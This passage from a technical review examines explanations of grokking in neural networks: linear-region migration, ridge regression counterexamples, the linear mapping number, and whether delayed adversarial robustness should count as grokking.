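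If shrinking weights cause both the change in LC and the late rise in test accuracy, then changing the weight decay should shift both together. The late rise should also still occur if the region boundaries are held in place while the weights shrink.

If the fall in LC causes generalization, holding the boundaries in place should prevent the late rise in generalization, and moving them away from the data early should make it happen sooner. The size of the Jacobian and the margins would have to stay matched between runs, because differences in either could also explain the result.

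An experiment could fix the region boundaries by copying the network when it first fits its training data. The frozen copy would determine which neurons are on for each input, while the original weights continue to train. The boundaries could then not move, although the output might jump across them. If test accuracy still rose late on MNIST, delayed generalization would not require region migration there either.

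Researchers have intervened on other proposed causes, but no one has published a comparable test for LC. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarizes a 2025 comparison of neural collapse, in which a network's representations of each class shrink towards a single point, and relative flatness, which reflects how little the loss changes when the weights do. Neural collapse could appear during memorization, well before generalization. Relative flatness changed sharply when generalization began. Preventing flat solutions delayed generalization, including in some settings where it had not been delayed before.

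*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes an even simpler intervention. In the setup of Power and colleagues, splitting the examples differently into training and validation sets reliably prevented the delayed improvement, even though the architecture, optimizer and dataset size stayed the same. The paper proposes that grokking requires a mismatch between the weights that suit the training set and those that suit the validation set. Its "regions" are sets of weights with a low loss, not linear regions of the input space. Measuring LC under both splits would show whether the migration of linear regions disappears along with the delay.

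In the closest existing intervention for MNIST, Walker and colleagues prevented generalization by keeping the Jacobian large. This changed the function's slope at the training points and not specifically the position of the region boundaries, so it doesn't show that LC is a cause.

### Grokking with boundaries that cannot move

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalizing large weights. In the proof, the model fits its training data early, its error on new data stays high for a long time, and that error eventually becomes small. A model that is linear in its inputs has an LC of zero throughout training.

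The delay arises because a model with more weights than training examples has directions in weight space that the examples don't constrain. The training loss quickly corrects the weights in the directions that the examples do constrain. In the other directions, only weight decay reduces the weights' random initial values.

A model with two weights is enough to see this. Let both weights start at 1, let the correct output always be 0, and let the only training example be $(1,0)$. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, each step of gradient descent gives

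$$\theta_1\leftarrow 0.8999\,\theta_1,\qquad \theta_2\leftarrow 0.9999\,\theta_2.$$

The training error is $\theta_1^2$, which falls below 0.01 after 22 steps. If both coordinates of new inputs vary independently with a mean square of 1, the test error is $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$. The test error takes about 23,000 steps to fall below 0.01, and halving the weight decay doubles that number.

The general result has the same form. Xu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time to generalize that is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where λ is the weight decay, and grows only logarithmically with the variance of the initial weights. Their main experiments used a model with 1,000 weights, 100 random training examples and a weight decay of 0.0001. With these settings, the bound implies that the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. The measured times closely followed the predicted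 dependence on λ.

They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons, but froze the hidden weights and trained only the output layer. Its training loss again fell long before its test loss, and weaker weight decay lengthened the delay. The network has many linear regions, but their boundaries depend only on the frozen weights, so the crossing count at any given input stays the same throughout training. This is a more direct counterexample than the linear model because the network has the boundaries that region migration requires, yet it groks without moving them.

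Delayed generalization also occurs in other models without moving ReLU boundaries. Miller and colleagues had already observed it in linear regression. Xu and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Mallinar and others, who found grokking on modular arithmetic in Recursive Feature Machines, which are neither neural networks nor trained by gradient descent.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay without weight decay. They trained a linear classifier on two classes that a line through the origin separates. The training points closest to that line, called support vectors, eventually dominate the gradient. If one class has more of them, they push the constant term $b$ away from its ideal value of zero. The learned line then lies at a distance of

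$$\frac{|b|}{\|w\|}$$

from the origin. The constant $b$ settles at a fixed value, but the weights $w$ keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so the line drifts back towards the origin very slowly.

The two-dimensional experiment by Vedantam and colleagues is weaker evidence about grokking. The inputs filled a square with sides of length 10, and accuracy on ordinary test points was close to perfect within about 100 passes through the data. The delay appeared only on test points within 0.01 of the correct line, where accuracy first fell and then recovered after about 100,000 passes. They write that they did not observe grokking in its usual form.

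The ridge regression results refute the general claim that grokking occurs because the partition changes, but they do not show that region migration is irrelevant in the networks studied in 2024. Xu and colleagues measured squared error rather than accuracy, and they had no decision boundary around which region boundaries could gather. Deep networks also learn new features, which neither the linear model nor the network with frozen hidden weights can do.

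The proof does offer a competing explanation for the MNIST perceptron. That network had large initial weights and a weight decay of 0.01, so its late improvement may also have come from weight decay slowly removing the random initial values. In that case, the boundaries could have moved as a side effect.

The same explanation doesn't fit the transformer trained on modular addition. According to the 2024 paper's general settings, it had no weight decay, and without weight decay the delay in ridge regression would be infinite. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, also observed grokking without weight decay. Their two-layer transformer learned division modulo 96, fitting its training data after about 5,000 steps and generalizing at about step 100,000. Grokking therefore seems to have more than one cause, and region migration could be one of them.

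### The Jacobian penalty on modular addition

Modular addition is also where the geometric account of Walker and colleagues works least well. They trained a one-layer transformer on the task, with and without their penalty on the size of the Jacobian. The penalty had sped up generalization on MNIST but made no difference here. When they froze the embeddings and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores, the network generalized earlier with the penalty than with weight decay.

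Their explanation is that the task has two kinds of solution. Nanda and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a transformer of this kind learns an algorithm. It represents each number $a$ by sines and cosines of angles such as $2\pi ka/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network scores each possible answer $c$ with terms such as

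$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

which are largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$. The other solution is what Walker and colleagues call a classification style, in which the network treats each pair of numbers as an input to assign to a class, much as it would an image. They argue that the penalty favours this style, whereas ordinary training of the transformer favours the algorithm. Freezing the embeddings makes the algorithm harder to learn, so the penalty becomes useful.

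They supported this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a few components account for most of a matrix's content. It is 0 for the values 1, 1, 1 and 1, and 0.75 for 4, 0, 0 and 0. The algorithm uses only a few frequencies, so it should produce high Gini coefficients in the embedding and unembedding matrices, but with the penalty the coefficients stayed low.

Low coefficients suggest that the network did not learn the usual form of the algorithm, but they don't show what it learned instead. Freezing the embeddings doesn't rule out the algorithm either, because a later layer could in principle compute the same sines and cosines from the frozen vectors if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers. Identifying the classification-style solution would require examining the trained layers directly.

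Walker and colleagues did not measure LC in these runs, but their result still limits how much a geometric explanation can account for, because the same penalty had different effects on two tasks that both show grokking. If a smoother function around the data were the general cause, the penalty should have helped on modular addition without freezing anything.

### The linear mapping number

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) linked grokking to a fall in the number of linear pieces a year before the 2024 paper. Its *linear mapping number* works with any activation function because it measures how straight the network's output is between pairs of inputs instead of locating region boundaries.

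For each pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, they compute the network's outputs at 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two. They then calculate $r^2$, the squared correlation between each output and the position along the line, and average it over the outputs. The result, $L_{ij}$, is 1 if the outputs change linearly and 0 if they follow a parabola symmetric about the midpoint between the inputs.

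The values $L_{ij}$ form a matrix. If $\tilde\lambda_k$ are the sizes of its eigenvalues, divided by their sum, the linear mapping number is

$$\mathrm{LMN}=2^{S},\qquad S=-\sum_k\tilde\lambda_k\log_2\tilde\lambda_k.$$

Suppose four inputs form two pairs, with $L_{ij}=1$ within each pair and 0 between them. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so $S=1$ and the linear mapping number is 2. If three inputs instead form one group and the fourth is on its own, the linear mapping number is about 1.75.

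Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on bitwise XOR of pairs of five-digit binary numbers. They used SiLU, another smooth activation function, and measured the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output. This number fell steadily between memorization and generalization on all three tasks, and its relation to the test loss was close to linear. In the addition run, pairs of inputs were more linearly connected on average just after generalization, at step 7,600, than just after memorization, at step 200.

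A quantity that changes throughout the plateau is more useful for predicting generalization than one that changes only when accuracy does. But the choice of layer matters, because the linear mapping number soon levelled off when measured from the embeddings or the second hidden layer, and did not indicate the coming generalization. On XOR, the linear mapping number also rose and fell again after test accuracy had reached 100%, so a network's complexity can change without any change in its accuracy. The turning points were 15 and 20, or five times three and five times four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between handling three and four cases for each pair of digits.

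De Mello Koch and Ghosh write that the linear mapping number is closely related to the total LC over the whole input space. The earlier two-neuron example of region migration shows that this isn't generally true. As its parameter $w$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average LC over the space stays the same, but the linear mapping number for the two training points rises:

| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
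| $r^2$ between the training points | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Linear mapping number | 1.01 | 1.41 |

Region migration can raise the linear mapping number because it puts a sharp step in the path from one point to the other. The fall that Liu and colleagues measured is evidence that the network became simpler between its inputs, but it does not confirm that region boundaries moved to the decision boundary.

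Linear models are also a problem for the linear mapping number, which is always 1 for a linear network. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage over the size of the weights, but in ridge regression the number stays at 1 while the size of the weights changes as the model generalizes.

Both measures also take more work than tracking the loss. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) calls approaches based on LC or on Fourier analysis "often overly complex and impractical" and recommends tracking the test loss instead. Comparing every pair of the 961 inputs for addition modulo 31 would take almost 10 million evaluations per checkpoint. But the test loss measures generalization itself, so it can show when generalization begins without explaining why.

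### Regions and circuits

In research on how networks work internally, a *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Humayun and colleagues connect circuits to linear regions by treating the neurons that are on in each region, and the weights between them, as a subgraph of the network. Crossing a region boundary adds one neuron to this subgraph or removes one. LC can then serve as a count of the different subgraphs in use near an input, and region migration leaves fewer of them near the data.

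They compare this with the "cleanup" that Nanda and colleagues found late in training on modular addition, when the network removes the components it had used for memorization. De Mello Koch and Ghosh adopt the same picture of one circuit per region and propose that training first fits the data and then compresses what it has learned. However, their experiments tracked the mutual information between the inputs and the hidden layers, not LC or the linear mapping number.

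A count of active subgraphs does not identify an algorithm. Multiplying the final layer of a two-class network by −1 reverses every prediction, so a test accuracy of 95% becomes 5%. Every neuron still switches on and off as before, and LC is the same at every input. A single algorithm can also use many subgraphs. A ReLU network that adds angles needs different neurons for different pairs of numbers, although it follows the same procedure for all of them. The active subgraph also contains every neuron that is on, including those with almost no influence on the answer.

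The analogy is even looser for the 2024 transformer, because a GeLU network has no exact regions and therefore no distinct subgraph for each region. To show that the fall in LC is the cleanup, researchers would have to identify the memorizing components in the same network, remove them, and check whether LC falls and test accuracy rises.

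## Whether delayed robustness counts as grokking

Delayed robustness counts as grokking only if the term covers more than ordinary test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues reported a late rise in robust accuracy in eight settings, but test accuracy rose late in only two of them. Their claim that deep networks "always grok" therefore depends on counting delayed robustness as grokking.

### The argument for "always"

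Humayun and colleagues do not set out their argument step by step, but it needs three premises:

1. Grokking is a late rise in accuracy on some held-out set, after the network has fitted its training data.
2. Adversarial versions of the test images are such a set.
3. Accuracy on them rises late in the ordinary training of deep networks.

The word "some" in the first premise matters most. Humayun and colleagues began by asking, "How subjective is the onset of grokking on the test data?" They wanted to know whether a network whose test accuracy doesn't change late in training might still improve then on other samples, and concluded that such samples can exist.

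The question is reasonable, because the timing of generalization depends on the test set. In the earlier ridge regression example with two weights, the only training input is (1, 0). The error on the test input (−1, 0) falls below 0.01 after 22 steps, but the error on (0, 1) takes about 23,000 steps to fall that far, so the same run shows grokking only on (0, 1).

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, used this dependence in a linear classification problem. Their training points lie at least a minimum distance from the correct boundary, while their test points all lie between the correct boundary and a tilted one. A classifier that learns the tilted boundary gets every test point wrong, although it may classify all the training points correctly. With large initial weights, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/ε to correct the tilt, where ε is here the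 variance of the weaker of the two input features. They also found a delay of the same order when the training and test points came from the same distribution, so the special test set was not essential.

### Whether adversarial examples are a test set

Humayun and colleagues generated new adversarial examples after every training update, whereas an ordinary test set stays fixed. Accuracy at steps 10,000 and 200,000 was therefore measured on different images, which seems to undermine the second premise.

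One can answer this objection by defining robust accuracy without mentioning an attack. Let $m(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at a test image $x$ if

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} m(x+\delta)>0.$$

The permitted box around each image is the same at every training step, and PGD only searches it. A rise in true robust accuracy is therefore an improvement on a fixed set of inputs, under a stricter rule that counts an image as correct only if the network classifies every point in its box correctly. Measured accuracy reliably tracks this improvement only if PGD searches equally thoroughly throughout training. If gradient masking weakens PGD late in the run, measured accuracy can rise without any change in true robustness.

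The stricter rule can also exaggerate a change. Suppose a network classifies 99.9% of the points in every box correctly at step 10,000 and all of them at step 200,000. Its average accuracy over the boxes rises by 0.1 percentage points, while its true robust accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. The change matters to anyone worried about attackers, but the network has corrected very few answers.

Accuracy on an ordinary test set has a milder form of this weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that a score with a threshold can jump without a matching change inside the network, and recommends also reporting continuous quantities such as margins. For robustness, one could report the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, averaged over the test images. The six perturbation sizes in the 2024 experiments give a rough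 version of this measure.

Adversarial examples also come from a different distribution than the training data. In modular arithmetic, the test set is the rest of the same table, so a network that fails on it has not learned the rule. But a shift in distribution does not by itself rule out grokking. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez (2025) call such a shift a key factor in grokking, and they reproduced it by sampling sub-categories of the data unevenly. Their shift does not depend on the network, whereas an attacker looks for the inputs on which the current network does worst.

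### Whether the claim could turn out false

If a late rise in accuracy on any held-out set counted as grokking, almost every network would grok. Suppose a network classifies 95% of 10,000 test images correctly at both step 10,000 and step 200,000, but between those steps 100 images change from wrong to right and another 100 change from right to wrong. Accuracy on the 100 newly correct images rises from 0% to 100%. This would be a poor example of grokking, because one can select those images only after seeing the results.

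Humayun and colleagues used a standard attack with the same range of perturbation sizes in all their image experiments, rather than selecting their examples in this way. Accuracy under that attack could have stayed flat, and with batch normalization it did. Delayed robustness is therefore testable if researchers fix the attack and the length of training in advance.

Humayun and colleagues write that the dynamics they observed in the linear regions always result in "delayed generalization or robustness", so either one is enough to satisfy the claim. The claim becomes harder to test as more properties count, and the list could easily grow. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, mention that performance on data from outside the training domain can also keep improving after validation accuracy has levelled off.

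The word "always" also conflicts with the paper's own results. Humayun and colleagues write that batch normalization "removes grokking", though in their summary table they allow that it may only delay the rise in robustness significantly. If every missing rise counted as a very long delay, "always" would no longer conflict with these results, but no finite training run could refute the claim. The CNN that Walker and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit the claim either, because it lost robustness late in training.

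Humayun and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusions, where they describe their observations as "hinting" that grokking is common. *Grokking Happens All the Time and Here is Why*, a conference listing of the work by Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, has an equally sweeping title but refers to "a large number of standard and practical settings". The experiments support a claim closer to this wording, namely that robustness often rises late in networks without batch normalization.

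### The logarithmic axis

In the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to rise near step 10,000 and almost matched test accuracy by step 200,000. That rise took up 95% of the run, but it fills only about 25% of the width of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 200,000. Even a rise at a constant rate would look like a late jump on this axis, because the second half of the gain, from step 105,000 onwards, would fall in the last 5% of the width.

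This matters if grokking has to be sudden. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether the definition requires a sharp transition, and they accepted gradual ones too. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024), co-written by Miller, calls suddenness an essential feature. It fits the same type of curve to training and validation accuracy, so that the timing and sharpness of the two rises can be compared. Fitting such a curve to robust accuracy would measure how sharply it rises, rather than leaving that to visual judgment.

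The objection applies equally to accepted cases of grokking. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, test accuracy rose between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, which is 90% of the run. In the ridge regression example with two weights, the test error halves about every 3,500 steps almost from the start, so the plateau appears only on a logarithmic axis. Xu and colleagues note that such axes are common in plots of grokking. A logarithmic axis can be justified, because some quantities change in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The size of a linear classifier's weights does so when gradient descent trains it on linearly separable classes.

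A slow rise therefore does not exclude delayed robustness from counting as grokking. The wait before the rise is a better basis for comparison. In the run by Power and colleagues, test accuracy stayed low for about 99,000 steps after the network had fitted its training data. The four-layer MNIST perceptron also had a long wait, with robustness starting to improve near step 10,000, well after test accuracy had peaked. The wait is less clear in the CIFAR-10 networks, where accuracy peaked only while LC was rising.

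### Three definitions and four cases

Published definitions of grokking range from narrow to very wide. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a narrow one, which requires near-perfect training accuracy at a time $t_{\text{train}}$ and near-perfect test accuracy only at a much later time $t_{\text{test}}$:

$$1\ll t_{\text{train}}\ll t_{\text{test}}.$$

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) requires only a lag in the loss: the training loss has to fall below some threshold before the test loss does. In the linear model studied there, the two losses are eventually related by

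$$L_{\text{test}}\approx\frac{L_{\text{train}}}{(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2},$$

where λ is now the ratio of the number of inputs to the number of training examples. At λ = 0.81, the test loss is 100 times the training loss. Both fall at the same rate, and the test loss simply reaches any given threshold later. The lag can become very long as λ approaches 1.

The third definition, which Walker and colleagues use, covers the late arrival of either generalization or robustness. The three definitions classify four of the cases in different ways:

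| Case | Late test accuracy | Lag in the loss | Late test accuracy or late robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on modular addition | yes | yes | yes |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, no batch normalization | no | yes, with a loose threshold | yes |
| Pythia during pretraining | no | little or none | no clear delay |
| CNN on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization | no | yes, with a loose threshold | no, or only much later |

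The narrow definition picks out the case that first surprised researchers, in which a network that seems to have only memorized its data later turns out to have learned the rule. But it also excludes some accepted cases. Networks trained on small MNIST training sets rarely reach near-perfect test accuracy, and Walker and colleagues used 85% as their criterion for grokking there. Moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can also change the measured delay considerably.

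*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes grokking even more narrowly, as delayed generalization with a test loss that does not fall steadily. The run by Power and colleagues fits this description because its test loss rose for most of the plateau. The ridge regression example with two weights does not fit, since its test error falls at every step.

Defining grokking as a lag in the loss makes it easy to analyse mathematically, but the definition includes almost every network that does better on its training data than on new data. By that standard, the claim that "deep networks always grok" is close to true but barely informative.

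The wide definition draws attention to improvements that ordinary test accuracy misses. A researcher who stopped training the ResNet18 when its test accuracy levelled off would have missed the later change in its robustness. The definition would also be natural if region migration caused both late generalization and late robustness, but the evidence for a common cause is weak.

The wide definition uses one word for changes that can occur separately. The ResNet18 generalized early and became robust late, while the two-layer network in Walker and colleagues' synthetic task generalized late and became robust later still. Someone who read only that a network "grokked" would not know which of these changes had occurred. The wide definition also makes it easy to mistake evidence of late robustness for evidence that late generalization is common.

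### Pythia as a test of the definition

Pythia is a difficult case even for the wide definition, because robustness in the 1.4-billion-parameter model rose relatively early in pretraining. Fahradyan and colleagues describe delayed robustness as "less evident" in large language models and attribute the early rise to the size of the training set. Yet they also conclude that delayed robustness occurs during the pretraining of language models and so extends beyond the settings studied in 2024.

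These two statements are hard to reconcile. If an early rise in robustness counts as delayed robustness, the term applies to any network that becomes more robust during training. If the rise has to come late, Pythia is a counterexample to "always".

Pythia also never reaches a point where it has fitted its training data, and both the narrow and the wide definition measure the delay from that point. The models are trained on most of their text only once or twice, and a sentence can continue in many ways, so they never predict nearly every token correctly. One could instead measure the delay from the point where ordinary accuracy levels off, as Fahradyan and colleagues do when they compare Pythia with their smaller networks.

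The explanation based on dataset size does suggest a similarity with grokking, since more training data shortens both kinds of delay. Networks trained on very large datasets may therefore show neither delay. One could test the explanation by training a Pythia model for many passes on smaller and smaller samples of the same text. If the explanation is right, the rise in robustness should lag further behind ordinary accuracy as the sample shrinks.

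### How later papers use the word

The wide usage has spread beyond the original research group. GrokAlign shares three of its four authors with the 2024 paper, so its use of the term is weak evidence of wider acceptance. Fahradyan and colleagues, who work at Cambridge and Oxford, adopted the wide usage independently. They call delayed robustness "adversarial grokking" and describe it as a third phase of training, after memorization and generalization.

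Other researchers cite the 2024 paper but still define grokking by test accuracy. *Beyond Progress Measures* lists it among studies that predict or monitor grokking, and defines grokking as an abrupt improvement in test accuracy after prolonged overfitting. In *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026) repeat the claim that grokking is pervasive and write that delayed robustness follows grokking if training continues. But in their own experiments, they count a run as grokking only if a lasting gap between training and test accuracy closes late. The claim that grokking is pervasive rests partly on CIFAR-10 networks that did not grok by that rule.

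Some papers treat robustness as a possible explanation of grokking instead of an example of it. Tan and Huang's *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) uses robustness to explain late test accuracy on modular addition and proposes training with perturbations to make it rise sooner. Humayun and colleagues' 2024 paper attributes both late generalization and late robustness to region migration, so Xu and colleagues are not quite right to summarize it as attributing grokking to delayed robustness.

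Xu and colleagues also describe grokking as "a consequence of specific training conditions" and show that changing the weight decay and other settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob removed the plateau in some tasks by making gradient descent move equally fast in all the main directions of the gradient. Both results are evidence against "always" in the narrow sense, but not against treating delayed robustness as a form of grokking, since its timing also depends on the network's width, the amount of data and whether the network uses batch normalization.

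Jeffares and van der Schaar take a position in between. They write that the definition of grokking "is not strict", and that researchers consider a case more typical of grokking when the delay is long, the training fit is nearly perfect and the rise is abrupt. On this view, delayed robustness can resemble grokking to varying degrees. They describe late gains in adversarial robustness as an extension of the original idea, and credit that extension to 2025 work by Prieto and others.

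They also report that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, a year after Humayun and colleagues claimed that deep networks always grok. Both groups can be right about the experiments, because only Humayun and colleagues count it as grokking when a ResNet18's test accuracy rises early and its robustness rises late.
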